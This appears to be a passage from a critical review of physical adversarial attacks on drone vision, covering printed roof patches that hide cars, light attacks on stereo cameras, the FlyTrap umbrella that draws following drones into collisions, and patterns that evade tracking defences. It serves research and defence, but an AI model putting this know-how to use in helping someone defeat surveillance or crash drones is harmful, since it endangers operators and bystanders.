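A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because of their temperature, so it works without daylight. The total power a surface emits is proportional to εT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvin and ε is its emissivity, a measure of how readily it radiates. A roof at 305 kelvin (32 °C) emits about 7 per cent more than a road at 300 kelvin if their emissivities are equal.

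Most papers and printing inks have similar emissivities, so a printed pattern that fools a colour detector largely disappears in a thermal image when the sheet is at an even temperature. The sheet can still change the car's thermal appearance by covering a warm roof. In strong sunlight, dark inks also absorb more energy than pale ones and get warmer, which can create a faint thermal version of the pattern that fades once the sun has gone.

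A drone with both colour and infrared cameras is harder to fool, since one object has to mislead the software in two very different kinds of image. Such attacks are still possible, and the patches that Long and colleagues photographed from drones were designed for detectors that combine the two. The success rates given earlier for these patches apply to colour images only, so they don't measure how much protection the infrared image adds.

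Thermal cameras also fail under ordinary conditions. Around dawn and dusk, a parked car and the road can reach almost the same temperature, which leaves little contrast between them. Dense fog weakens infrared radiation as well as visible light. The thermal sensors on small drones usually have far fewer pixels than the drones' colour cameras, so a distant car spans fewer pixels even when it stands out clearly.

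### Attacks made of light

Some attacks replace the printed pattern with light. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) points out that the attacker then doesn't have to touch the object. The attacker can also switch the light off, leaving nothing for an investigator to find. Sharifi and colleagues list three kinds that could threaten drones: spotlights that exploit automatic exposure, infrared lasers and cast shadows.

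A bright spotlight in the frame can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens everything else. An infrared laser can add a spot or tint that some camera sensors record but people nearby don't see. A shadow changes the brightness of part of an object without any light-emitting equipment. However, the evidence Sharifi and colleagues cite for infrared lasers and shadows comes from studies of traffic signs, not aerial images. A sign faces the camera at close range, while a car roof appears small in a drone's image and may be in full sun.

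Sunlight is a serious obstacle to attacks that project light onto a surface. A 3,000-lumen projector lighting four square metres of roof adds 750 lux, less than 1 per cent of direct sunlight. Published tests were often at short range, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes one with the projector 1.5 metres from the object. A laser concentrates its light much more but is difficult to aim, and *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) notes that one laser-beam attack was sensitive to small errors in position.

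Papers differ on which light-based attacks work in daylight. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) cites research that used reflected sunlight because earlier light-based attacks failed by day. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022) calls its method the only light-based attack that works in the daytime. Shadow attacks are an exception to this claim, since shadows are strongest in direct sun, but the shadows move as the sun does. With the sun halfway up the sky, the tip of a two-metre pole's shadow moves roughly 0.7 to 1 metre an hour, depending on the sun's path.

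Another exception is *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which attacked a flying drone by shining light directly into the pair of cameras the drone uses to avoid obstacles. Light aimed into a lens doesn't have to outshine the sun on a roof. The attack exploits how two cameras measure distance, although Sharifi and colleagues cite it as their example of exploiting automatic exposure.

Such a pair calculates the distance to an object as

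z = fb/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras and d is the object's shift in position between their two images. Suppose f is 700 pixels and b is 10 centimetres. A lamp seven metres away shifts by ten pixels. If the software wrongly matches two different bright spots that are 140 pixels apart, it calculates a distance of half a metre. Zhou and colleagues caused this kind of mismatch with light from two sources, and also with the coloured spots that bright light produces inside a lens. They needed no access to the drone's software or images.

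In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the attack lights created false obstacles at ranges of up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. In one daytime demonstration, a flying DJI drone detected an obstacle half a metre away when the lights were seven metres from the drone. The attack could make the drone stop or drift. An earlier attack that Zhou and colleagues cite controlled a drone only indoors, from three metres or less.

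These results show that light can disturb a real drone in daylight, but the attacks targeted obstacle avoidance, not the detection of cars or people below. The range also limits which drones are exposed. A drone that inspects a building or lands in a garden may come within 8 metres of someone on the ground, while one that surveys a car park from 60 metres stays well beyond the longest range tested, even at night.

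## What tests with printed patterns show

Few researchers have printed an adversarial pattern and photographed it from above. *CBA* (2023), which proposes an attack on aerial detectors, describes physical attacks in this field as "somewhat scarce". Two of the papers report the same five minutes of video, so there are fewer separate tests than papers. The results range from an 80 per cent fall in a car's detection score to no effect, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the tests.

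### An early digital test

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), one of the first studies of aerial patches, tested whether unprinted patches could hide aircraft in satellite images from YOLOv2, an older detector. A patch a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aircraft cut average precision to 5.6 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for random noise of the same size. A patch half as wide and half as high, covering 1 per cent of the box, cut it to 37.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for noise. About nine tenths of the smaller patch's effect therefore came from its design rather than from covering part of the box.

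The researchers expected a printed patch to have a similar effect because their calculation simulated changes in size, rotation, noise and contrast, but they hadn't tested one. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, several other early attacks on aerial images also lacked a physical test.

The 2020 study varied the size of the patch relative to the aircraft. That ratio stays the same when a camera moves away, so the study is not evidence that patches weaken with viewing distance, although Shrestha and colleagues cite it as such.

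### Three cars in two places

Du, Chen and colleagues carried out one of the first aerial tests with printed patches, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put the patches on or around three cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

Few attackers could prepare as thoroughly as the researchers did. They had full access to the model they attacked, a version of YOLOv3 that they had adapted to overhead images of cars. They also computed the patches for each place from photographs they had taken there beforehand from the same height.

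The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.84 metres. The other design consisted of three strips around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. Du and colleagues measured the effect with the ratio

score ratio = mean objectness with the pattern / mean objectness without it,

so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Place and height | Car | Pattern | Light | Movement | Score ratio |
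|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Still | 0.251 |
| | Grey | Roof | Shade | Still | 0.255 |
| | Grey | Roof | Both | Moving | 0.343 |
| | Grey | Around | Sun | Still | 0.429 |
| | White | Roof | Sun | Still | 0.285 |
| | White | Roof | Shade | Still | 0.197 |
| | White | Roof | Both | Moving | 0.286 |
| | White | Around | Sun | Still | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Still | 0.509 |
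| | White | Roof | Sun | Still | 0.746 |
| | Blue | Roof | Shade | Still | 0.208 |

The ratio measures how much of the car's average score remains when the pattern is added, not how often the detector misses the car. Suppose a car without a pattern scores 0.95 on average and the detection threshold is 0.50. With a ratio of 0.251, the average falls to 0.24, and the detector probably misses the car in most frames. With a ratio of 0.509, it falls to 0.48, so the detector may find the car in one frame and lose it in the next. With a ratio of 0.746, it falls only to 0.71, and the detector usually still finds the car.

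### One set of measurements in two papers

Woo and Lee's 2026 paper contains the same eleven ratios for the same patterns, light and movement, and the caption of its table cites Du and colleagues. Its frame counts, 5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park, are exactly the sums of the frames that Du and colleagues recorded with and without patterns. The two papers therefore report the same physical test, with measurements from 2021. The digital results for the side street differ somewhat from the earlier ones, which suggests that Woo and Lee recomputed the patches.

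The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.197 to 0.343 for roof patches in physical environments, but that range covers only the side street, which was filmed from a building. In the car park, the only place filmed from a drone, two of the three ratios showed a much weaker effect, at 0.509 and 0.746.

The thousands of frames also make the evidence look stronger than it is. At 25 frames a second, the whole data set lasts less than five minutes, and the side-street video without patterns lasts 21 seconds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so having only three cars and two places limits the evidence far more than the number of frames does.

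### Height, light and the missing control

The roof patches worked less well in the car park than on the street. For the grey car in the sun, the ratio rose from 0.251 to 0.509, and for the white car from 0.285 to 0.746. The extra 20 metres of height may explain part of this, but the camera, the surroundings and the patch also differed.

Sun and shade made no consistent difference. On the street, the patch worked better in shade on the white car but not on the grey one. In the car park, only the blue car stood in shade, and its scores were already lower without a patch, so its ratio of 0.208 isn't good evidence that shade helps the attacker.

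The digital tests predicted the printed patches' results well on the street but poorly in the car park. On the street, the digital roof patch cut objectness by 71 per cent, a ratio of about 0.29, and the printed patches had ratios of 0.197 to 0.343. In the car park, the digital patch cut objectness by 88 per cent, a ratio of about 0.12, but none of the three printed patches brought the ratio that low.

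Du and colleagues tested random control patterns only digitally. In the digital car park tests, a random pattern on the roof cut scores by 51 per cent. The printed adversarial patches cut the scores of the grey and white cars by 49 and 25 per cent, so covering part of the roof could account for both results. Only the blue car's score fell by clearly more, at 79 per cent.

The evidence that the patch's design matters, beyond the effect of covering part of the car, is stronger on the street. There, the random pattern cut digital scores by 29 per cent, while the printed roof patches cut real scores by 66 to 80 per cent. A direct test would have needed a printed random pattern on the same cars. Covering alone can have a large effect. In Woo and Lee's digital test, an unoptimised roof pattern alone cut mAP from 56 to 20 per cent.

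### On the car or around it

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around the car lowered objectness more than a roof patch did, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more.

The roof patch worked better than the three strips in both physical comparisons. With the car still and in the sun, the ratio on the grey car was 0.251 with the patch and 0.429 with the strips. On the white car, it was 0.285 with the patch and 0.748 with the strips. The patch had about one square metre of printed pattern, while the strips together had nearly two.

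Woo and Lee attribute the difference to how much each design depends on its position. Software puts the strips in the exact positions used in the calculation. On a real street, a small error in placement, a partial obstruction or a change of viewpoint alters how the strips line up with the car. A patch on the roof moves with the car, so it stays aligned.

The strips are also narrow. Shrestha and colleagues assumed that one pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground for their simulated patch. At that scale, a strip is less than four pixels wide, while the roof patch is 21 by 15 pixels. Blur may therefore merge much of a strip with the road at a level where the roof patch could still work.

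Two comparisons from one building can't settle which placement is better in general. In the 2020 digital test, a patch beside the aircraft did much worse than one on top, leaving average precision at 83.3 per cent. But Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report powerful physical attacks with patterns that surround the target without covering it. They chose this placement after attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences the detector, showed that the target's surroundings mattered.

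### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a very different conclusion after a test in California, calling the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property, with and without printed patches in the scene. The team, most of whom worked at the research organisation RAND, recorded 22 videos, mainly from 400 feet (122 metres).

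The researchers attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the others were trained further on satellite images, photographs from aircraft, or drone images of a military vehicle. The researchers computed patches with full access to each version, then ran all four on every image that contained a printed patch, so the test covered both white-box attacks and transfer between versions. Each attack aimed either to hide an object or to make the detector report a false one.

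Conditions were harder for the attacker than in the Australian test. Hartnett and colleagues computed their patches on existing image collections, which looked different from the desert. Glare from the bright sun, dust from the Jeep's wheels and trees that partly hid the Jeep all changed how the patches looked to the camera.

Height may explain much of the failure. If the drone's camera had the same field of view as the simulated camera in the earlier sections, each pixel of its 1,920-pixel-wide video covered about 11 centimetres of ground from 122 metres up, and a patch one metre wide would span about nine pixels. In the EVD4UAV benchmark, patches had already lost their effect on YOLOv8 at 20 pixels.

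The glare, dust and trees also made it harder for the models to identify the unpatched Jeep, so frames in which a model misses it are not evidence that patches fail.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples don't seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time. They add that they didn't vary the conditions systematically, judged some results by eye, and didn't use state-of-the-art models. Their test on one Jeep at one site shows that a patch can fail badly outdoors, but not that patches in general are harmless.

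### Model cars and an upper bound

Shrestha and colleagues tested a printed version of their patch on two die-cast model vehicles. Models are a reasonable substitute for real vehicles in one respect, because a car at one-twentieth scale photographed from 1.5 metres fills as many pixels as a full-size car photographed from 30 metres.

The researchers took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the patch and one without, from almost directly overhead and in three kinds of light. They calculated the equivalent altitude from the known length of each model vehicle. For 21 pairs, it was within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. RetinaNet, the attacked detector, found the vehicle in every photograph in these 21 pairs, with or without the patch.

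No successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the patch succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no successes in 21 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3 per cent. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time.

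This bound is too low if the 21 attempts aren't independent, and they probably aren't. They come from only seven camera poses, each photographed in several kinds of light, and two photographs of the same model from the same position have much in common. Shrestha and colleagues themselves treat the seven poses as the independent units when they analyse changes in the detector's confidence. Doing the same for the bound gives

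1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 1 − 0.652 = 0.348,

or about 35 per cent. The test therefore excludes a patch that works half the time under these conditions, but not one that works a quarter of the time. Even this assumes that different poses of the same vehicle are independent. If the two vehicles are the units, the bound rises to 78 per cent.

The detector's scores suggest that the attack was very weak. They fell by 0.024 on average, mostly because of a fall of 0.150 in one pose. In each of the other six poses, the average change was at most about 0.011.

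One printed patch did succeed, lowering the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356. The researchers had excluded that pair because its equivalent altitude was below the simulated range. The result fits the expectation that patches work better at low altitude, but the score without the patch was already close to the 0.50 threshold, and one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

### An unexplained comparison

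Shrestha and colleagues compare their bound of 0.133 with a simulated success rate of 0.121 for near-overhead views. Because the simulated rate is below the bound, they conclude that the printed test doesn't rule it out. But they don't name the model that produced the simulated rate, and no success rate in their tables equals 0.121.

It doesn't seem to belong to RetinaNet, on which the same patch had a simulated success rate of 0.051 over all views. None of the four detectors exceeded 0.11 at any angle. It also doesn't match SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model, where the patch's rate was 0.289 within 10° of overhead and 0.127 over all views.

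RetinaNet's own success rate in simulation is a better comparison for a printed test on RetinaNet. That rate was only 0.051, at which 21 independent attempts would produce no successes about a third of the time. The printed result could therefore well have occurred even if printing had not weakened the patch.

The test also can't confirm the steep decline with altitude described earlier, because that decline was found with SegFormer-B0. The researchers tried to test this model on the photographs, but it outlined the clean vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24, so they report its physical success rate as undefined. The model did worst at the closest range, perhaps because the vehicles filled more of the frame than any it had trained on, or because die-cast metal looks different from a rendered car.

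The vehicles stood indoors or on a driveway, and the patch lay on a pickup's cargo bed instead of a roof. The photographs were not taken from a flying drone, so they lack the effects of vibration, movement and a long stretch of air between camera and target. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing the bound as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Why the results conflict

The table compares these tests with the one by Long and colleagues, whose printed patches reportedly worked from up to 100 metres.

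| Test | Height | Objects | Attacked model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 40 m (building), 60 m (drone) | Three cars | YOLOv3 | Video without a pattern | Score ratios of 0.197 to 0.748 |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 122 m (drone) | One Jeep | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | Video without a pattern | Attacks "entirely ineffective" |
| Long and colleagues | Up to 100 m (drones) | Cars, with three patches | Detectors that combine colour and infrared | No control reported at each distance | Maximum distances of 90 to 100 m, without success rates |
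| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent to 21 to 49 m | Two model vehicles | RetinaNet | Photograph without a pattern | No successes in 21 pairs |

The results conflict partly because the studies measure the effect differently. Du and colleagues report falls in score, while Shrestha and colleagues count only vehicles that the detector no longer finds. The white car in the car park lost a quarter of its score, which Du and colleagues count as an effect but Shrestha and colleagues would probably count as a failed attack.

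The patches also differed before anyone printed them. Du and colleagues computed their patch for the exact places where they filmed, and it was very strong in digital tests. The patch on the model vehicles had to work from many views and against two kinds of vision model while meeting strict printing limits. In simulation it beat its control against RetinaNet by less than two percentage points, so its failure in print doesn't establish that printing ruins a strong patch.

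Shrestha and colleagues describe their result as consistent with two independent studies, by Hartnett's team and by Woo and Lee. But Woo and Lee's physical measurements come from Du and colleagues, whom Shrestha and colleagues cite elsewhere as evidence that attacks work in the physical world. Shrestha's team has therefore used the same video as evidence both for and against the effectiveness of physical attacks. The video shows that the effect varied widely between cars and places, but not that it disappeared.

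### What a decisive test needs

In a better test, researchers would fly a drone over full-size vehicles and record each one unmarked, with a printed control pattern and with the adversarial patch. They should record the three versions in quick succession and in varying order, so that a passing cloud doesn't favour one of them. They would need to repeat this at several heights and angles and report the ground sample distance. Before the main session, they should also check that each model finds the unmarked vehicles, since the attempt to test SegFormer-B0 failed because the model didn't find them.

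More vehicles and separate passes would provide more information than extra frames would. Testing ten more cars, for example, would show whether the effect depends on colour, shape or roof size.

Smaller effects need larger tests. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need on the order of 100 pairs to distinguish a success rate of 0.121 from zero. Distinguishing a patch from its control can take far more. In simulation, RetinaNet missed 5.1 per cent of vehicles with the patch and 3.4 per cent with the control. Detecting a difference that small with 80 per cent power would take about 2,200 independent views of each pattern, by a standard calculation. If the rates were 50 and 10 per cent, about 20 views of each would be enough. A patch strong enough to worry most operators should therefore take fairly few views to confirm, provided the views are independent.

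### What a natural appearance costs

Most optimised patches have bright, abstract patterns that a person could easily notice on the car or in the drone's video. An attacker who wants a less noticeable patch has less freedom in designing it, and studies disagree about how much that weakens the attack.

The lowest estimate comes from *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*. Its method uses an image generator to keep the patch's colours close to those of the surroundings, and relies on changes in texture to mislead the detector. The paper reports mAP within 2 percentage points of a conventional patch's in digital tests, and better results than the conventional patch in specific physical settings. But the researchers found that methods for making natural-looking patches for ground-level cameras worked less well on drone images.

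Other results suggest a greater loss of effectiveness. When Adhikari and colleagues made their small patch less colourful, it lost much of its effect. Shrestha and colleagues compared an unrestricted two-metre patch with one that had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking and obey limits on colour and detail. In near-overhead views, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 0.555 to 0.223, even though the calculation for the restricted patch ran for twice as many steps. The drop reflects the combined effect of making the patch look ordinary and making it printable.

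Hiding the attack in texture may also make it less effective at altitude, where fine detail disappears first. A muted patch that works from 20 metres could fail from 60, where a garish one might still have some effect. Matching the surroundings also limits where the patch can be used, since a sand-coloured pattern that blends into a desert stands out on asphalt.

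## Attacks that change where the drone flies

Hiding a parked car from a drone's vision software rarely changes the drone's flight. When the software also steers, however, each error moves the camera, so the next image is taken from a new position. The adversarial pattern may work better or worse from there, or it may be out of the frame. Whether the first error grows or corrects itself depends on how the pattern and the drone's controls interact, which a test on separate images can't measure.

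### How an error grows or settles

Suppose a drone follows a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away, using a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels. The tracker's box is then 700 × 1.8 / 12, or 105 pixels, high. The drone stores that height when it starts to follow and holds its distance by keeping the box the same size. It flies forward when the box shrinks and backs away when the box grows.

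The person now holds up a pattern that makes the tracker draw its box around a region half as tall as the person.

| True distance | Person's height in the image | Height of the box | Distance implied by the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 105 pixels | 52.5 pixels | 24 m |
| 9 m | 140 pixels | 70 pixels | 18 m |
| 6 m | 210 pixels | 105 pixels | 12 m |

At 6 metres the box is back to its original height, so the drone stops. In general, if the pattern reduces the box to a fraction r of its proper height, a drone that started at distance d₀ stops at

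d = r d₀.

A constant error therefore moves the drone a limited distance before the loop settles. For the drone to keep approaching, r must fall as the distance d shrinks and stay below d/d₀ throughout. Bringing the drone from 12 metres to half a metre requires an r of 1/24, which corresponds to a region 7.5 centimetres high. At 12 metres, such a region spans about four pixels, too few for a tracker to follow reliably. A pattern that draws the drone that close therefore needs features of several sizes, so that the tracker can switch to a smaller one as the camera begins to resolve it.

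The drone can also recover from the error. If the person puts the pattern away when the drone is at 6 metres and the tracker finds them again, the box jumps to 210 pixels and the drone moves back to 12 metres.

Real drones also have momentum and respond with a delay. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 1.5 metres during a 0.3-second delay, so it may overshoot the point where the loop would have settled.

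### The FlyTrap umbrella

FlyTrap, which researchers at the University of California, Irvine, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, exploits this loop with patterned umbrellas. Xie and colleagues computed the patterns with white-box access to four trackers: MixFormer, which uses a transformer, and three versions of an older design called SiamRPN.

They compared two kinds of pattern. For the progressive design, software enlarged each video frame step by step to imitate an approaching drone, drew the umbrella at each distance and averaged the pattern's effect over the sequence. The simpler design left out the simulated approach. Both designs also raised the tracker's confidence in the wrong box, because a drone's controller acts only on boxes with enough confidence. Against MixFormer, the progressive pattern looked like a cascade of shapes and the simpler one like a standing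 person.

Xie and colleagues derive the same relation as in the example above, with an extra factor for the umbrella's size relative to the person. But they treat the shrinkage as a ratio of lengths in their proof and measure it as a ratio of areas in their scores. A box with half the area is 71 per cent as tall, so if the umbrella and the person are the same size, the drone would stop at 71 per cent of its original distance, not at half as the paper states. The distances measured in the physical tests don't depend on this formula.

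To find out how much the computed design adds, the researchers compared it with a photograph of the followed person. They used software to place the photograph on the umbrella in recorded video, at the size that worked best. The table gives the score described earlier, which averages success over stricter and looser thresholds.

| Pattern on the umbrella | Same person and place | New place | New person | New person and place |
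|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 36.0% | 27.3% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Simpler design | 33.9% | – | – | – |
| Progressive design | 53.6% | 61.8% | 56.6% | 34.0% |

The columns come from different test videos, so only figures in the same column can be compared. The photograph did slightly better than the simpler design when it showed the right person in the right place, but it lost most of its effect when both were wrong. The progressive design did better than the photograph in every column.

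### Tests with a drone carried by hand

The paper's introduction reports a 100 per cent success rate in white-box physical tests. In those tests, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella, rather than flying it, until the tracker's box returned to its original size, the point where a flying drone would have stopped. Xie and colleagues repeated this for each umbrella from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. They counted three levels of success: 9 metres, the range of a net gun; 6 metres, the range of a light attack on the drone's cameras; and half a metre, close enough for a collision.

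All six combinations of tracker and umbrella met the 9-metre target in every trial, but some trials started within that distance. If the seven starting points were one metre apart, four of them were within 9 metres.

The half-metre target is a better test. Both progressive umbrellas met it in all seven trials, while the four simpler ones never did. This fits the worked example, in which a single feature stops the drone partway. However, seven successes in seven trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65 per cent. The researchers also tested the umbrellas with the same person and in the same place as in the videos they had used to compute the patterns, and they carried the drone, which removed the effects of wind, momentum and delay.

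### Three commercial drones

The flights with commercial drones are stronger evidence of a practical weakness, because the researchers had no access to the software. They flew each drone ten times.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

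The two smaller drones follow at about 2 metres, their factory setting, so the longer target distances don't apply to them. Ten flights are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 26 and 88 per cent.

The umbrella that worked on all three drones was the simpler design computed against MixFormer. Such a pattern should draw a drone partway in and then stop working, and the Mini 4 Pro's results seem to fit this. In one recorded flight, its tracking box locked onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone flew forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5. But the Mini 4 Pro never reached the umbrella in the ten test flights.

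The Neo and the HoverAir had only 1.5 metres to cover before a collision. Xie and colleagues suspect that these lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the state of the tracker and speed up to catch an object that seems to have shrunk. A short delay in the controls could then cause a crash. Obstacle sensors may also matter. The Mini 4 Pro has them, but the original HoverAir X1 does not, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). Because the starting distances differed, it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed.

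As a control, the drones were also shown a plain black umbrella. None of the three reacted to it in ten repeated tests, so covering the person isn't enough. One of the umbrellas that failed on these drones had much the same distribution of light and dark as the one that worked, which suggests that the design matters and not just its brightness.

Xie and colleagues don't report any flights against a printed picture of a person, which would have been a more demanding control. On video, the photograph had worked about as well as the simpler design. It is therefore unclear from the flights whether the computed details of the successful umbrella made it any more effective than its human shape alone. If the details didn't help, making trackers resistant to adversarial patterns might not solve the problem, because the software would still need to distinguish a person from a picture of one.

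### Distance, angle and light

An umbrella that draws a drone closer appears in more detail as the attack succeeds, unlike a roof patch, which loses detail as the drone climbs. With the simulated camera from the altitude section, an umbrella one metre wide spans 59 pixels at 12 metres and 119 at 6 metres, so it covers about four times as much of the image.

The extra pixels gained by approaching strengthen the attack only if the pattern has finer features for the camera to resolve. Xie and colleagues filmed printed umbrellas with a 4K phone camera at a range of distances and ran the trackers on the video afterwards. As the camera came closer, the tracker's box covered a smaller share of the progressive umbrellas, but its share of the simpler ones hardly changed because the tracker stayed on the same region. The trend was even clearer with the researchers' own drone camera, which recorded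 only 640 × 480 pixels.

The umbrellas worked well out to 20 metres, and several still had an effect at 30 or 40, although the researchers had computed their patterns from footage taken within 20 metres. That covers the usual range of consumer drones that follow people, but not that of police models with powerful zoom lenses. One of these can read a number plate from about 250 metres, according to a 2023 *Wired* article that Xie and colleagues cite. A zoom lens would give the pattern more pixels, but an attack that halved a distance of 250 metres would still leave the drone out of reach, and the person below might never notice it.

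The researchers tested viewing angle only in simulation, because it is hard to control outdoors. They had computed the patterns for a camera within 5° of the direction the umbrella points. Success changed little up to about 10° but fell substantially by 30°, perhaps because the calculation didn't include the wider angles. Foreshortening can't explain much of the fall, since a flat surface tilted by 30° keeps 87 per cent of its area in the image. With the roof patch, by contrast, the loss of pixels could account for most of the decline with angle. The umbrella's holder can compensate by turning it towards the drone, which isn't possible with a patch fixed to a roof.

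There are no comparable figures for light. The calculation varied the pattern's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and the flights took place outdoors, but the paper doesn't give separate results for sun, shade or dusk. *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026), a university news release, states that the attack can work in varied weather and light. That may be true, but the published tests don't measure how much either one changes the success rate.

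### Checks that the umbrella can evade

Several published defences look for inconsistencies over time or between models. Xie and colleagues tested their patterns against three of these defences, then recomputed the patterns to evade them. One defence, PercepGuard, uses the shape and movement of the last ten boxes to check whether the object behaves like a pedestrian. Another, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with a person detector and a model that estimates body and limb positions. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

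| Check | No umbrella | Plain umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap recomputed to evade the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard detected most of the original attacks but almost none of those recomputed to evade it. VOGUES still raised an alarm in about half the cases, but it raised one even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so an operator following people in the rain would soon learn to ignore it. Evading the detectors made the attack only a little less effective. Against MixFormer, its score fell from 78.7 per cent to 76.8 per cent with the pattern made to evade PercepGuard and to 69.4 per cent with the one made to evade VOGUES.

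The third defence, VisionGuard, monitors the drone's own motion for sudden changes. In a flight simulator it missed the attack at every threshold tested, including settings that caused false alarms during normal following. VisionGuard was designed for detectors, whose errors tend to flicker from frame to frame, whereas a tracker's error is steadier. A slowly shrinking box looks like a person walking away at an ordinary pace. The test used only one normal sequence and one attack sequence, each about 130 frames long.

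These patterns existed only on video or in simulation. The umbrella that worked on commercial drones was neither progressive nor computed to evade a consistency check. No printed umbrella combined all three abilities that the paper demonstrates separately: drawing a drone into contact from 12 metres, evading a consistency check and working on software that the attacker can't inspect.

Xie and colleagues also find other known defences of little help. Most methods for training a more resistant model, or for proving that a patch can't change its output, are designed to prevent wrong labels rather than boxes of the wrong size. One defence built for trackers cleans each image with repeated gradient calculations, which the researchers judge too slow for a drone that must keep its target in view. DroneXL suggests requiring a second sensor to confirm a change in distance before the drone acts on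 it, and flagging implausible flight paths. Flagging would work poorly against a pattern that imitates a person walking away, because the resulting flight path is plausible.

People nearby may not notice the attack either. When the researchers showed 200 people a FlyTrap umbrella and eight ordinary ones, only ten picked the FlyTrap umbrella as the most suspicious.

The team informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. DJI confirmed this to Military.com but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products aren't for military purposes, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026). The article includes no reply from HoverAir. Xie told Bell that people should reconsider using such drones in public or for law enforcement if they are this easy to take control of. The flights support that concern for three consumer models at short range, but the team didn't test a police drone.

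### A pattern carried by another drone

An umbrella with an adversarial pattern can draw a drone only towards the person holding it. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting the pattern on a second drone, so that an attacker could place it anywhere in the target drone's view and choose the direction of the error.

They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a small network developed for the Crazyflie, a miniature drone. From an image of 160 × 96 pixels, the network estimates how far away a person is, how far to the side and above or below, and which way the person is turned. The controller uses the estimate to keep the person in the centre of the view. There is no box to shrink, so the pattern has to make the network report a particular position. If p̄ is the position the attacker wants, C′ the image with the patch in it and f the network, the calculation makes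 the distance

‖p̄ − f(C′)‖

as small as possible, averaged over many images and several wanted positions. It also works out where the patch should appear in the image and how large it should look, which determines where the attacking drone has to fly.

In this first study, the researchers inserted the patch into 4,028 stored images, a tenth of which they kept for testing, and did not fly a drone. A single patch worked best with up to four wanted positions. Beyond that, results became more variable, partly because the network's training images showed few people high or low in the frame. The starting image also mattered. Patches that started as a face ended with mean errors of 0.024 to 0.052, compared with 0.053 for random noise and 0.099 for a white square. Hanfeld and colleagues conclude that starting from a human image helps, although one of their three faces did no better than noise.

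Later the same year, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with two real drones. The attacking drone carried a different patch on each side and turned to show one or the other. It was meant to lead the victim along a smooth curve that reached half a metre to either side of the middle. The table gives the victim's average distance from that curve.

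| Present in the flight space | Mean distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Victim and person | 0.57 m |
| Victim and attacking drone | 0.47 m |
| Victim, person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

The victim came closer to the attacker's path, but the figures are weak evidence of control. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would have been 0.32 metres away on average, slightly less than the best result here. The person also drew the victim away from the attacker during the second half of the third test, and Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person's route happened to lower the error. They attribute the generally large errors to drag from the patch, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast. They report no flight with a blank or random sheet, which would have shown whether the pattern had any effect beyond that of another drone being present.

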